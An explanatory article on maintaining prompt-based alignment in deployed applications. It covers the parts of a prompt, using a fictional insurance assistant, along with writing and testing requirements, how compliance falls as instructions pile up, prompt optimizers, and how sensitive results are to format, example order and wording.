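# Prompt-format sensitivity and the upkeep of prompt-based alignment across tasks

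## Aligning a model through its prompt, and why this needs upkeep

Prompt-based alignment means getting a language model to behave as intended through its prompt alone, without changing the model. A language model is a program that continues text. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, determine which continuation it produces. A company that builds a product on such a model usually leaves the weights as they are and instead writes a prompt, a page or so of instructions, facts and sample answers that its software sends to the model with every customer's question.

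A chatbot user who gets a poor answer can reword the prompt and try again, but a prompt inside software runs without someone there to reword it after each poor answer. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) call this a transactional prompt, meaning a reusable instruction that runs inside an automated workflow with new input each time. They collected 57,640 of these from public code on GitHub, a count that excludes closed commercial software. Such a prompt has to work on inputs its author never saw. It may also stop working when its text, its task or the model behind it changes, so it needs upkeep, the recurring work of testing, repairing and re-tuning a prompt after it is first written.

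### The parts of a prompt

The prompt below shortens and rewords the worked example in Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models. The insurer is fictional, and the line about length is not in the original.

```
You are Eva, an assistant for Acme Insurance. Answer questions
about Acme's policies and help people get a quote.

Policies: car, electric car, two-wheeler
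Office hours: Monday to Friday, 9 to 5

Rules:
1. Discuss only the policies listed above.
2. If someone wants a policy Acme does not sell, say so politely.
3. Make no promises on Acme's behalf.
4. Do not guess at future products.

Example: a good reply to "Do you insure small businesses?" is
"I'm afraid we don't, but we do cover cars and electric cars."

Answer in plain text, in no more than 80 words.

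Customer's message: {MESSAGE}
```

Everything before the last line is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. It opens with a role ("You are Eva"). The policies and office hours are background facts, and the numbered rules are instructions in the narrow sense. The reply about small businesses is a few-shot example, a solved case that shows the model what the developer wants. Anthropic recommends including at least four or five such examples. The output format comes next, and the last line contains a slot, in braces, that the software fills with the customer's message.

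Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists examples among the most reliable ways to steer a model's format, tone and structure. It also advises varying them, because a model can pick up unintended patterns. If every sample reply in Eva's prompt began with an apology, Eva might well apologize even when giving the office hours.

The fixed text together with its slot is a prompt template. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, define a template as a function that takes one or more variables and returns a prompt. Eva's template $T$ turns a message $m$ into the prompt $T(m)$, so ten thousand different messages make ten thousand different prompts with the same fixed text. Programmers also call the slots placeholders, as in *From Prompts to Templates* (2025). OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers who use the GPT models, similarly compares the developer's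 text to a function definition and the user's messages to its arguments.

Researchers divide prompts into slightly different components. Schulhoff and colleagues list six common ones: directive, examples, output formatting, style, role and additional information. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of how developers revise prompts in software repositories, started with those six, then merged two and added another to suit the prompts in its data. The meaning of "prompt" has also changed. It now refers to the whole text, but Schulhoff and colleagues point out that in an influential 2020 paper it referred only to the item to translate, and the instruction to translate it was called the "task description".

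The position of each part of a prompt can also matter. In Anthropic's code, the system prompt contains only the sentences that introduce Eva. The facts, examples and rules go in the first user message, followed by a prewritten reply of "Understood". Both come before the customer's first message, so both serve as standing instructions, but they may not have equal priority. OpenAI, for example, ranks messages by sender and gives developer messages priority over user messages.

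### One sequence of tokens

Software joins these parts into one string before the model receives them, then splits the string into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Chat templates*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used library that runs open models, explains that a chat model still just continues a sequence of tokens. Only special control tokens, which mark where each message begins or ends, distinguish a system message from a user message. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are chat models fine-tuned from the same base model, but they need different control tokens, and Hugging Face warns of drastically worse performance with the wrong ones.

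In symbols, let $x$ be the token sequence of the whole prompt and $y$ the reply, with tokens $y_1, y_2$ and so on. The model assigns the reply the probability

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Every factor is conditioned on all of $x$. Suppose a colleague tidies Eva's prompt by replacing the colon after "Policies" with a dash. This changes $x$ into a slightly different sequence $x'$, and the model now computes $P(y \mid x')$. The two distributions may be almost identical, and a well-trained model ought to make them so, but nothing in the mechanism forces them to agree. A language model has no step that discards layout, unlike a compiler, the program that translates source code for a computer, which removes most blank lines before the code runs.

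A prompt's format, as distinct from its wording, is its layout of separators, spacing, casing and numbering. Researchers have found that formats with the same meaning can score very differently, even though a change of format looks minor to a human editor. Prompts still need some layout. OpenAI recommends headings and tags that mark where sections and documents begin and end, to help both the model and the people who read the prompt. It adds that the best content and order may depend on the model.

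### What alignment covers here

In AI safety research, "alignment" often refers to whether an AI system's aims agree with human values. Here it has a narrower meaning that concerns the model's outputs. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a review of research and policy on system prompts, describes the goal as aligning models with the goals and values of stakeholders, including developers, users and policymakers. It observes that researchers discuss this goal both as a broad aim, such as user safety, and as concrete, testable behaviors. Upkeep mostly concerns the concrete behaviors.

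For Eva, these fall into four kinds. The model should follow the developer's intent, which means staying on insurance when a customer asks for a poem. It should refuse improper requests, such as a demand for a promise that Acme will pay a claim, but still answer ordinary questions about claims. It should be honest and not invent coverage that a policy lacks. It should also keep to the format. These requirements can conflict. For example, a truthful answer about exclusions may not fit into 80 words, and the current prompt gives no indication of which requirement takes priority.

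Providers also shape a model's behavior by training it toward conduct they choose, before any developer writes a prompt. OpenAI publishes its choices in the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how that document ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Developers and users cannot override its hard rules, but they can override its defaults. An implicit preference is enough to change a default on tone or style, while overriding the default of truthfulness takes an explicit instruction. A developer's prompt can therefore set Eva's topic and manner but cannot lift a hard rule, and the model falls back on its defaults for whatever the prompt leaves out.

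Those defaults belong to the model, so a prompt that works today depends partly on defaults that aren't written in it. Neumann and colleagues stress that even stating a value explicitly in natural language does not guarantee that the model will behave accordingly. OpenAI similarly describes its own document as partly a target that its production models do not yet fully meet. The instruction "Make no promises on Acme's behalf" may make promises less likely, but the size of that effect needs to be measured.

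### Fine-tuning and representation edits

A developer who wants more than a prompt can deliver has two main alternatives. One is fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by continuing its training on new examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a version in which the developer supplies prompts with correct responses, often written by people, and gets back a model that more reliably produces the desired style and content. For Eva, a file of good support conversations would replace some of the rules. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, however. New users can no longer join, and existing users can start training jobs only for the coming months. Developers can still fine-tune models whose weights are public.

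A representation edit changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers each layer computes as the model runs, but not its weights. In the simplest case, the developer picks a layer and replaces its activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a steering vector, a direction associated with some trait such as politeness, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) surveys the variants. Some methods steer only at the last token of the user's query and rely on the effect to spread through the reply. Others compare the activations with the steering vector to decide whether to intervene on each input. All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which the usual commercial interface does not provide. Editing a prompt doesn't require that access, which is much of its appeal.

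### Three events that create upkeep

The same ease means that prompts change often. Someone edits the prompt because the office hours have moved, the legal department wants a fifth rule or a customer complained. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) lists code changes, model updates and user feedback as causes of prompt changes. User feedback tends to be a request for one more sentence. Since all parts of the prompt share one token sequence, that sentence changes the input for every question, including unrelated ones. A rule written to stop Eva from promising payouts could make Eva evasive about what a policy plainly covers. Whoever added the rule will probably test it on little besides the complaint that led to it.

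The prompt also needs upkeep when the team adds a task. Anthropic's guide splits the support conversation into greeting, product information, keeping to the topic and producing a quote, and it advises developers to prompt and evaluate the model for each. If Acme wants Eva to take claims as well, the team could add instructions for claims to the existing prompt, but this would change the input for the four older tasks and might conflict with rules that suited them. For example, a customer who reports an accident needs some assurance that Acme has registered it, but the third rule forbids promises. A separate prompt for claims would leave the old one intact, but the team would then have two prompts to maintain and would need a way to send each message to the right one.

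Finally, the model itself gets replaced, by either the developer or the provider. OpenAI cautions that even different snapshots (dated, fixed versions of a model, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14) within one model family could produce different results. It strongly recommends that developers pin an application to one snapshot, which keeps the model constant until the provider retires that snapshot. The replacement has its own default behavior. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would make assumptions. On such a model, Eva might ask an extra question of a customer who only wanted a quote, even if the prompt hasn't changed. OpenAI offers alternative prompt wording for this and tells developers to evaluate it with their own model and workload.

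### The cycle of work

Schulhoff and colleagues describe prompt engineering as a loop of running the prompt on a set of inputs, evaluating the outputs, and modifying the template. That loop fits one prompt on one model. Maintaining many prompts over several years requires a longer loop, which starts with stating what each prompt must achieve. For Eva, this means breaking the four sorts of behavior into requirements, each a single testable statement of what outputs must do or avoid, such as "no reply exceeds 80 words".

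Next, the maintainer scores the prompt against its requirements, then scores variants that mean the same thing to learn how much of the result depends on accidents of layout or wording. If the results fall short, the maintainer optimizes the prompt, either by hand or with a program that searches for a better-scoring one. The search needs these measurements because it will favor whatever raises the score.

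A prompt that works on one model may then have to move to another, perhaps because a smaller model would answer Eva's customers at a lower price. An upgrade raises similar problems under more pressure, because the application is already serving customers, the old model has an end date, and behavior that used to pass its test may now fail. In both cases the maintainer goes back to the requirements and measures again, which is only possible if someone has kept the old prompt, its tests and its past scores. OpenAI advises developers to store production prompts in their application code, where changes to them go through the same review and testing as any other change. Its own service for saved prompts is due to shut down on November 30, 2026, so its users will have to move their prompts. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda, treats it as an open question how developers should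 document, version, review, reuse and retire prompts.

The last step is to estimate how much upkeep the prompts need. Every requirement needs test cases, every test run costs money, and somebody has to read the failures. Checking one prompt with a dozen test cases may take an afternoon after each change. Forty prompts on three models make 120 combinations to check, and at some point fine-tuning a model, editing its representations or using fewer prompts may take less time and money than another round of repairs.

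## Writing down and testing what a prompt must achieve

A rule that stops Eva from promising payouts can also change how Eva answers ordinary questions, and retesting the original complaint won't reveal that. Upkeep therefore starts with a list of requirements and a test for each, so the team can check whether fixing one problem has caused another.

Even edits that look like improvements carry this risk. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a technical report on testing LLM applications, found that generic additions to a prompt could help one task and harm another, and that the effect varied with the model and where the addition was placed. It recommends treating every prompt change as a possible regression, meaning that a behavior that passed its test before the change may fail afterwards.

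Many teams have no systematic tests. In interviews for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), developers described a never-ending cycle of collecting cases, updating the prompt and testing again. Their test cases were often informal, sometimes a list in a shared document. One participant recalled sessions of an hour or two in which three developers tried queries on the system and checked the logs.

### What a prompt leaves out

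Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call the underlying problem underspecification. A prompt omits essential requirements, so several valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible. In their running example, the prompt for a trip adviser covers the task, a friendly tone and a ban on handling bookings, but not visas or weather. A user who asks about a week in China in July might get a visa reminder from one model but not from another.

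Reading a few outputs is a poor way to find such gaps. An output reveals a missing requirement only if the requirement is relevant to that input, the model violates it, and the developer notices. If the examples are independent, the number a developer must read to find the gap with probability $p_s$ is

$$N = \frac{\log(1-p_s)}{\log(1-p_{\text{relevant}}\cdot p_{\text{violated}}\cdot p_{\text{noticed}})}.$$

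If a requirement applies to 20% of inputs and the model violates it half the time, about one example in ten will contain a violation. A developer who spots every violation needs to read 29 examples for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a developer who misses half of them needs to read 59. The developer has to do this for each requirement, and again after every change to the prompt or the model.

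### From a list to a set of tests

Yang and colleagues collected requirements in three ways that a maintainer could also use. They extracted some from existing prompts, brainstormed others by imagining how the application might fail, and found the rest through error analysis, running prompts on smaller models and looking for faults in the outputs. GPT-4o did most of this work, and people then chose which candidate requirements mattered. The team kept 20 for each of three tasks: trip advice, code explanation and product descriptions.

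Error analysis supplied 41.7% of the final 60 requirements, existing prompts 35% and brainstorming 23.3%. Only 14.3% of the requirements from existing prompts were conditional, meaning that they apply only to some inputs, compared with 40% of the full list. A team that builds its list from its old prompts alone will therefore miss many special cases.

Each requirement should cover one thing and be checkable. "The output should be interesting" is too subjective to check. Asking for examples in fewer than 280 characters combines two requirements, so a failed test wouldn't show which one the output missed.

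The next step is to write the tests. A script can count Eva's 80 words or search for Markdown symbols. Requirements about meaning usually need an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. Scripts are better wherever they work, because judges can be far too generous. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes an experiment by Harada and colleagues with ten simultaneous instructions. A judge rated 65.7% of the answers fully compliant, while a program rated 21.3% fully compliant.

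For this reason, someone has to compare the judge's verdicts with a person's. Yang and colleagues sampled up to ten passes and ten failures per requirement, 1,095 verdicts in all, and a human annotator agreed with 95.6% of them. Deliberately including failures matters because, if a model nearly always complies, a judge that passes everything will look accurate on a random sample.

Finally, the team must hold back some test data while it repairs the prompt, because editing a prompt until it passes the same cases teaches the team little about how it will handle new ones. Yang and colleagues split 200 inputs per task into 30 for training, 70 for validation and 100 for testing. They refined the judges on the training inputs and reported results only on the test inputs.

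### One requirement, from wording to pass rate

One trip-adviser requirement in the study reads: "The output should highlight any visa or entry requirements specific to the suggested destinations." A script can't test this reliably, so the judge needs a plan. In the study, one model drafted such a plan for each requirement and another applied it. For visas it might run as follows:

1. Work out where the traveler starts and which destinations the reply suggests. If the trip crosses no border, the requirement does not apply and the output passes.
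2. Look for a statement about visas or entry rules.
3. Check that the statement concerns the suggested destination. "Remember to check visa rules" fails.

Suppose 40 of the 100 test requests involve travel abroad, and the model gives specific visa information in 10 of those 40 replies. The 60 domestic trips pass automatically, so the pass rate is 70%, even though the model met the requirement in only 25% of the relevant replies. In general, if a requirement applies to a share $a$ of inputs and the model meets it at rate $q$ on those, the pass rate is $1 - a(1-q)$. If the developer then adds a line about visas to the prompt and 36 of the 40 replies comply, the pass rate rises to 96% and the rate on relevant inputs to 90%. The developer would also rerun the other 19 tests to see whether the new line harmed anything else.

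These counts are invented, but the study's judge instructions do automatically pass a requirement on any input it doesn't apply to. This inflates the scores of conditional requirements. A requirement that applies to one input in fifty would score 98% even if the model never met it, so a team should also record the pass rate on relevant inputs.

### How models handle unstated requirements

To measure the effect of leaving a requirement out, Yang and colleagues built 20 prompts for each task. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, in a rotating pattern, so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts. They tested every output against all 20 requirements, including those its prompt left out.

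In 41.1% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini met a requirement at least 98% of the time even though the prompt didn't state it. That threshold allows only two failures in 100 outputs, and a judge that agrees with humans 95.6% of the time can't reliably measure such a small failure rate. On average, though, accuracy was 22.6% lower when the prompt left a requirement out, and in the worst case it was 93.1% lower. These two figures are almost certainly differences in percentage points, because the paper's other accuracy changes are, wherever it also gives the underlying scores, even though it writes them with a percent sign.

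Models guessed format requirements in 70.7% of cases but conditional ones in only 22.9%, even counting the automatic passes. They also guessed 65.2% of the requirements that came from existing prompts, but only 21.5% of those from error analysis. Developers often seem to specify what the model would do anyway and omit instructions it needs.

Unstated requirements were also less stable. Across prompts that differed only in which requirements they stated, the pass rate of an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than double that of a stated one. When the team excluded requirements that conflicted with others, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but stayed above 7 for unstated ones. So adding a rule about public transport could change whether the trip adviser mentions safety for solo travelers, a largely unrelated topic.

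Replacing the model caused similar trouble. Yang and colleagues compared three snapshots of GPT-4o and, separately, three versions of Llama 3 70B. Accuracy fell in 22.9% of cases, each case being one requirement under one prompt across one update. It fell by more than 20 points in 5.9% of cases with unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot was 48% less likely than its May 2024 snapshot to produce skimmable product descriptions. New versions tend to follow explicit instructions better, but their default behavior changes. Tests run at an upgrade should therefore include requirements that the prompt doesn't state.

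The same patterns appeared on two more tasks, health advice and lesson planning, where 4.3% of unstated requirements and 2.3% of stated ones regressed. The experiments are still small and synthetic, since the researchers generated the prompts from a template and did not study developers at work.

### Why not state everything

Putting all 20 requirements into the prompt is the obvious remedy, but it may lower accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested prompts that stated 1, 5, 10 or 19 of them. Average accuracy was 98.7% with one requirement, but with 19 it fell to 85.0% on GPT-4o and 79.7% on Llama-3.3-70B.

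Some requirements conflict. In 11.4% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered accuracy on the other by more than five points. For example, asking for a code explanation that beginners can follow clashed with asking for a description of error handling. But some of the largest drops had no obvious conflict behind them, such as the 81.3-point drop in GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples.

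These averages also understate the problem for anyone who needs a reply that meets every requirement. If a model met each of 19 requirements 85% of the time and its failures were independent, it would meet all 19 in about 5% of replies ($0.85^{19} \approx 0.046$).

The models in this experiment date from 2024, and newer ones can keep track of far more items, at least when each item is just a word to include. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test and found that newer models included all 500 words, and that GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000. Arize, which sells software for testing AI applications,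 cautions that including words is only a proxy for following instructions in general.

How compliance is scored matters as much as the type of instruction. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still omits 50 of them. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) counted only the essays that met every rule. Most of the rules named words to include or avoid, and five fixed ones covered matters such as length and the closing sentence. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a fully compliant essay 94% of the time with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and never with 80. A model that met each rule independently 96.5% of the time would also comply fully in about 24% of essays with 40 rules, so a model that rarely breaks any one rule can still fail most of the time on a long list.

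Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found the same compounding with harder, artificial constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. GPT-5.5, the strongest of 15 models, fell below 50% full compliance at seven constraints, and 12 of the models did so at three or fewer. Overall, failures on different constraints were nearly independent, with exceptions such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. It met 22.4% of individual constraints and passed the same share of whole tasks, which suggests that its replies tended to meet either all the constraints or none. Asking models to plan first did not help, and letting them correct their work allowed them to handle only one or two more constraints.

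Few application prompts consist of banned letters. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests requirements closer to those in Eva's prompt or the trip adviser's, such as keeping a persona or staying within a scope. The 14 models tested met 90.6% of individual requirements. They met every requirement in 75.7% of tasks with one to three requirements, but in only 28.3% of tasks with 15 to 20. Impossible combinations can't explain the drop, because the researchers kept a task only if a strong model had satisfied every requirement in at least one of eight attempts. Lists this long are also realistic. The 75 expert-written prompts in ComplexConstraints, a test from the data company Surge AI, have about 21 scoring criteria each.

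Xu and colleagues found that the success rate on each requirement stayed between 84% and 93% however long the list was, whereas Yang and colleagues found that it fell as the list grew. Newer models may partly explain the difference. The tasks probably matter too, since Xu's team wrote each set of requirements to fit together and Yang's lists contained conflicts.

These studies don't give a single safe number of instructions. Kutomanov tried to measure one with the simplest possible rules, each replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 such rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better, but a team that uses it will still need to measure compliance on its own list of instructions.

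### Choosing which requirements to state

Anything a developer leaves out of a prompt depends on defaults that may change, but each added line makes the model more likely to miss something. One way to address this is to divide a long task into several with shorter instructions, as *AGENTIF* (2025) suggests. In this benchmark, whose instructions average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, performance generally declined as instructions grew longer or included more constraints.

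Yang and colleagues keep a single prompt but let a program decide what goes into it. Their Bayesian optimizer treats each requirement as a switch, $r_i = 1$ if the prompt states it and $r_i = 0$ if not, and looks for the combination

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \{0,1\}^n} f(r),$$

where $f(r)$ is the average accuracy over all requirements, including the ones switched off. Nineteen switches allow more than half a million combinations. The optimizer tries only nine, using earlier scores to choose the next, so it finds a good combination and not necessarily the best one. A second optimizer, COPRO-R, rewrites the prompt instead. It adapts COPRO, a general-purpose optimizer, by scoring each candidate prompt with the requirement tests. Its rewrites put requirements in a more logical order, merged related ones and sometimes dropped a few.

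The researchers applied both to the 19-requirement prompts on Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives average accuracy on held-out inputs and prompt length in tokens.

| Task | Original prompt | COPRO-R | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code explanation | 75.4%, 342 tokens | 84.2%, 337 tokens | 77.3%, 187 tokens |
| Trip advice | 80.3%, 299 tokens | 81.1%, 281 tokens | 81.0%, 170 tokens |
| Product descriptions | 83.5%, 303 tokens | 91.3%, 220 tokens | 92.2%, 147 tokens |

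COPRO-R gained 5.8 percentage points on average and the Bayesian optimizer 3.8, which average to the paper's headline improvement of 4.8%. Neither gained even one point on trip advice, and two general-purpose optimizers, including the original COPRO, made performance on that task slightly worse. The paper reports a relative token saving of 43% for the Bayesian prompts, and the averages in its table give savings of 43% to 51%, depending on the task.

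Part of COPRO-R's advantage came from spending more on scoring. On code explanation, the researchers also gave ordinary COPRO the same budget, about $5 per run, which let it try 60 prompts instead of nine. It finished only 0.2 points behind COPRO-R, though it took 2.8 times as long. The comparison still depended on the requirement tests, which supplied the accuracy figures for both methods.

The Bayesian optimizer drops a requirement from the prompt when the current model performs well without it, but the next model may not. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the full list of requirements, testing all of them in the background, and choosing again which ones to state whenever the model changes.

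## Measuring how format, wording and order change results

A pass rate is measured on one prompt with a particular layout and wording. If Eva's rules were written as a paragraph instead of a numbered list, the same tests might give a different pass rate. A sensitivity test estimates the size of such differences by scoring several prompts that mean the same thing. This matters for upkeep because most edits change a prompt's layout or wording along with its content. A team that doesn't know how much layout and wording alone affect results may credit a new rule with a gain that came from an added line break.

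### Running a sensitivity test

The team first fixes everything that should stay constant: the model snapshot, the test inputs, the scoring method and the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its tokens. Suppose Acme also uses a model to sort customers' messages by policy, with a few solved examples in the prompt. Each example could take any of these forms:

```
Message: Do you cover scooters?
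Topic: two-wheeler

MESSAGE - Do you cover scooters?
TOPIC - two-wheeler

message:: Do you cover scooters? || topic:: two-wheeler
```

The team should decide which changes to allow before it sees any scores, so that nobody keeps trying layouts until one scores badly. It also has to check that the variants mean the same thing. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a change if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. They used an LLM judge to check 2,400 questions altered in the riskiest ways, such as splitting words or adding typos, and it rejected only five. The exceptions are easy to miss. For example, breaking up the phrase "greater than" can change the logic of a question.

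Next, the team runs every variant on every test input and scores the outputs with some metric $m$, which could be accuracy or the pass rate on one of Eva's requirements. For variants $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and test data $D$, the spread is

$$\max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D).$$

If the scores of ten layouts range from 74% to 83%, the spread is 9 points. Along with the spread, the report should give the original prompt's score, the number of variants and the number of inputs. It also helps to run the unchanged prompt several times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and that variation would otherwise look like an effect of the layout.

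### How much spread chance produces

Even formats that are equally good will show a spread. Imagine ten formats that each have a true accuracy of 80%, and score each on 100 items drawn independently. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or 4 points. The highest and lowest of ten independent, normally distributed values lie about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, so the expected spread is about 12 points from chance alone. With 1,000 items per format, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the expected spread to about 4.

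Adding formats, by contrast, widens the expected spread, because extreme scores become more likely by chance. Twenty equally good formats, each tested on 100 items, would have an expected spread of about 15 points. A 15-point spread over 20 formats is therefore no evidence of greater sensitivity than a 12-point spread over ten.

Scoring all formats on the same items reduces the noise. An unlucky draw of hard questions then lowers every score, so its effect mostly cancels out when the team compares them. The remaining noise comes from items that flip, meaning the model gets them right with one format and wrong with another. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two formats' results on the same item, sharing the items multiplies the expected spread by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Suppose 8% of items flip between any two of the ten formats, half in each direction. Then $\rho$ is 0.75 and the expected spread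 halves, to about 6 points with 100 items and 2 points with 1,000.

Shared items also allow a paired test. Say format A gets 820 of 1,000 items right and format B gets 800. On separate sets of items, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.75 points, so a 2-point lead would mean little. On the same items, the team can ignore everything that both formats got right or both got wrong and count only the flips. Perhaps 50 items are right only under A and 30 only under B. If the formats were equally good, each flip would be a fair coin toss. McNemar's test measures the imbalance as

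$$\frac{(50-30)^2}{50+30} = 5,$$

and equally good formats would produce a value this large only about 2.5% of the time.

The test assumes that someone chose the two formats in advance. Ten formats make 45 pairs, and the best and worst formats will often look significantly different by chance. Scoring those two again on fresh items gives a fairer comparison.

### FormatSpread

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) automated the whole procedure in a program called FormatSpread. It generates formats from a grammar, a set of rules for building them. The basic unit is a field, written $f(d)\,s\,\langle\text{text}\rangle$, where $d$ is a descriptor such as "Passage", $s$ is a separator such as a colon and a space, $\langle\text{text}\rangle$ is a slot for the text, and $f$ is a function that changes only the descriptor's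 casing. Other rules join fields and number list items.

The program can change the separators, the spacing, the casing, the brackets around item numbers and the numbering itself, for example from A and B to I and II. The wording of the descriptors stays the same, so two formats are equivalent if they apply the same rules to the same descriptors. Sclar and colleagues exclude combinations that a person would be unlikely to write, such as a line break after "Input:" but none before "Output:". The instruction changes with the numbering, so it never refers to "A or B" when the options are I and II.

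Scoring every format on every item soon becomes expensive. With 320 formats and 1,000 items, a full test takes 320,000 model calls. FormatSpread needs only the best and worst formats, so it uses Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among many uncertain options:

1. Give each format a probability distribution over its possible accuracy, centered on the original format's score. If that score is 80%, the starting distribution is Beta(20, 5), which has a mean of 80%.
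2. Draw one random value from each format's distribution and choose the format with the highest draw.
3. Score that format on a small batch of items it hasn't seen, then update its distribution. If it gets 12 of 20 right, Beta(20, 5) becomes Beta(32, 13), whose mean is 71%.
4. Repeat until half the budget has gone. Then spend the other half choosing the lowest draw each time, starting from the counts already collected.

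A format that does badly early on rarely produces the highest draw after that, so the program makes few more calls with it during the first half. With 51,200 calls, 16% of the full test, Thompson sampling found a spread within 1 point of the true one. Dividing the same number of calls equally among the formats gave a spread within 4 points.

Sclar and colleagues used 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks from a public collection. They tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5, all now several generations old. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. Each score was based on 1,000 items, so chance would account for less than 5 points. The typical spread was therefore probably real, although noise may have inflated it.

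Some differences in accuracy between formats were far too large to be due to chance, reaching 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. On a stereotype classification task, replacing two colons with spaces raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Under a second scoring method, the format with colons scored higher, at 61% compared with 33%, so the scoring method can create part of the difference.

Larger models, more few-shot examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate sensitivity to format. Over 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56. The two models' medians aren't directly comparable, because Sclar and colleagues had to score GPT-3.5 by matching the text of its answers, while they scored LLaMA by comparing the probabilities it gave to each valid answer. GPT-3.5's median is also further below the earlier median of 7.5 than the numbers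 suggest, because the earlier one came from only ten formats and the spread tends to grow as more formats are tested.

The choice of format could reverse a comparison between models. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the other led by at least 2 points with a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant by McNemar's test. How well a format worked for one model was also only weakly related to how well it worked for another.

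The study offers few rules about which changes a prompt's maintainer should avoid. On their own, casing and bracket style did not predict accuracy, while separators and numbering did on some tasks. The researchers also tested chains of three formats, each differing from the last by one small change. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along about 33% of the chains, the share expected from random ordering. They conclude that improving a format one small step at a time may not work. They may be right, but they scored each format on only 250 items, so noise alone could scramble the order of formats whose true accuracy differs by a point or two.

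Sclar and colleagues accept that a team building a product can choose one format that works well enough. For that team, the spread indicates how much a careless edit to the format might lower performance.

### The order of examples and answer options

FormatSpread kept the few-shot examples in a fixed order because order also affects results. Five examples, the upper end of Anthropic's suggested minimum, have 120 possible orders, and eight have 40,320. A test would normally sample ten or twenty orders and report the spread, as with formats.

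*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews two 2021 studies that drew attention to the problem. Lu and colleagues found that reordering the same examples could change accuracy greatly, and that the best order for one model often failed on another. Zhao and colleagues reported shifts of up to 30% from small changes to a prompt's setup, including its labels and phrasing. They reduced these shifts by calibration, which adjusts the model's output probabilities. For instance, if a prompt biases a model toward "car" whatever the message, calibration lowers the probability of "car" on every input. Calibration removed only part of the variation and requires access to the model's output probabilities.

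A later study by Bertsch and colleagues found that models given hundreds of examples became much less sensitive to their order. Few prompts like Eva's contain that many, so a maintainer who adds a sixth example should also test where to place it.

Multiple-choice questions have a similar weakness. A model may favor a particular letter, such as A, or position, such as first. To tell these apart, a tester can move the answers while the letters stay in place, then change the letters while the answers stay in place. The size of the effect varies. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites an experiment by Guan and colleagues in which reordering the answer choices lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 2% to 3%, and adding few-shot examples narrowed the gap slightly. This effect is small compared with the figures for separators and spacing, but an application that asks a model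 to pick from a list does so thousands of times, and any bias would favor the same options each time.

### Rewording the instructions

Paraphrases are harder to test than layouts because no grammar can guarantee that two sentences ask for the same thing. The largest early study, *State of What Art?* by Mizrahi and colleagues (2024), covered 6.5 million instances and examined whether paraphrased instructions changed the ranking of models. It called for evaluating models with many prompts instead of one.

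Some wording changes unintentionally alter the task slightly. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes an experiment by Leiter and Eger with more than 720 prompt templates for having a model grade translations and summaries. Changing the numeric range for the grades could strongly affect the rankings. A team that uses an LLM judge should therefore keep the judge's prompt fixed too, or a change from a 5-point to a 100-point scale might look like a change in Eva.

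*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of wording. It took 12,000 instructions, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write ten variants of each, and ran all 132,000 prompts on one model, Qwen-plus. Another model, Grok 4 Fast, graded the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average grades also tended to have grades that varied less between versions, and a linear fit between the two measures had an R² of 0.70. The paper calls this relationship a scaling law, but part of it is arithmetic, because one very low grade among 11 both lowers the average and raises the variation.

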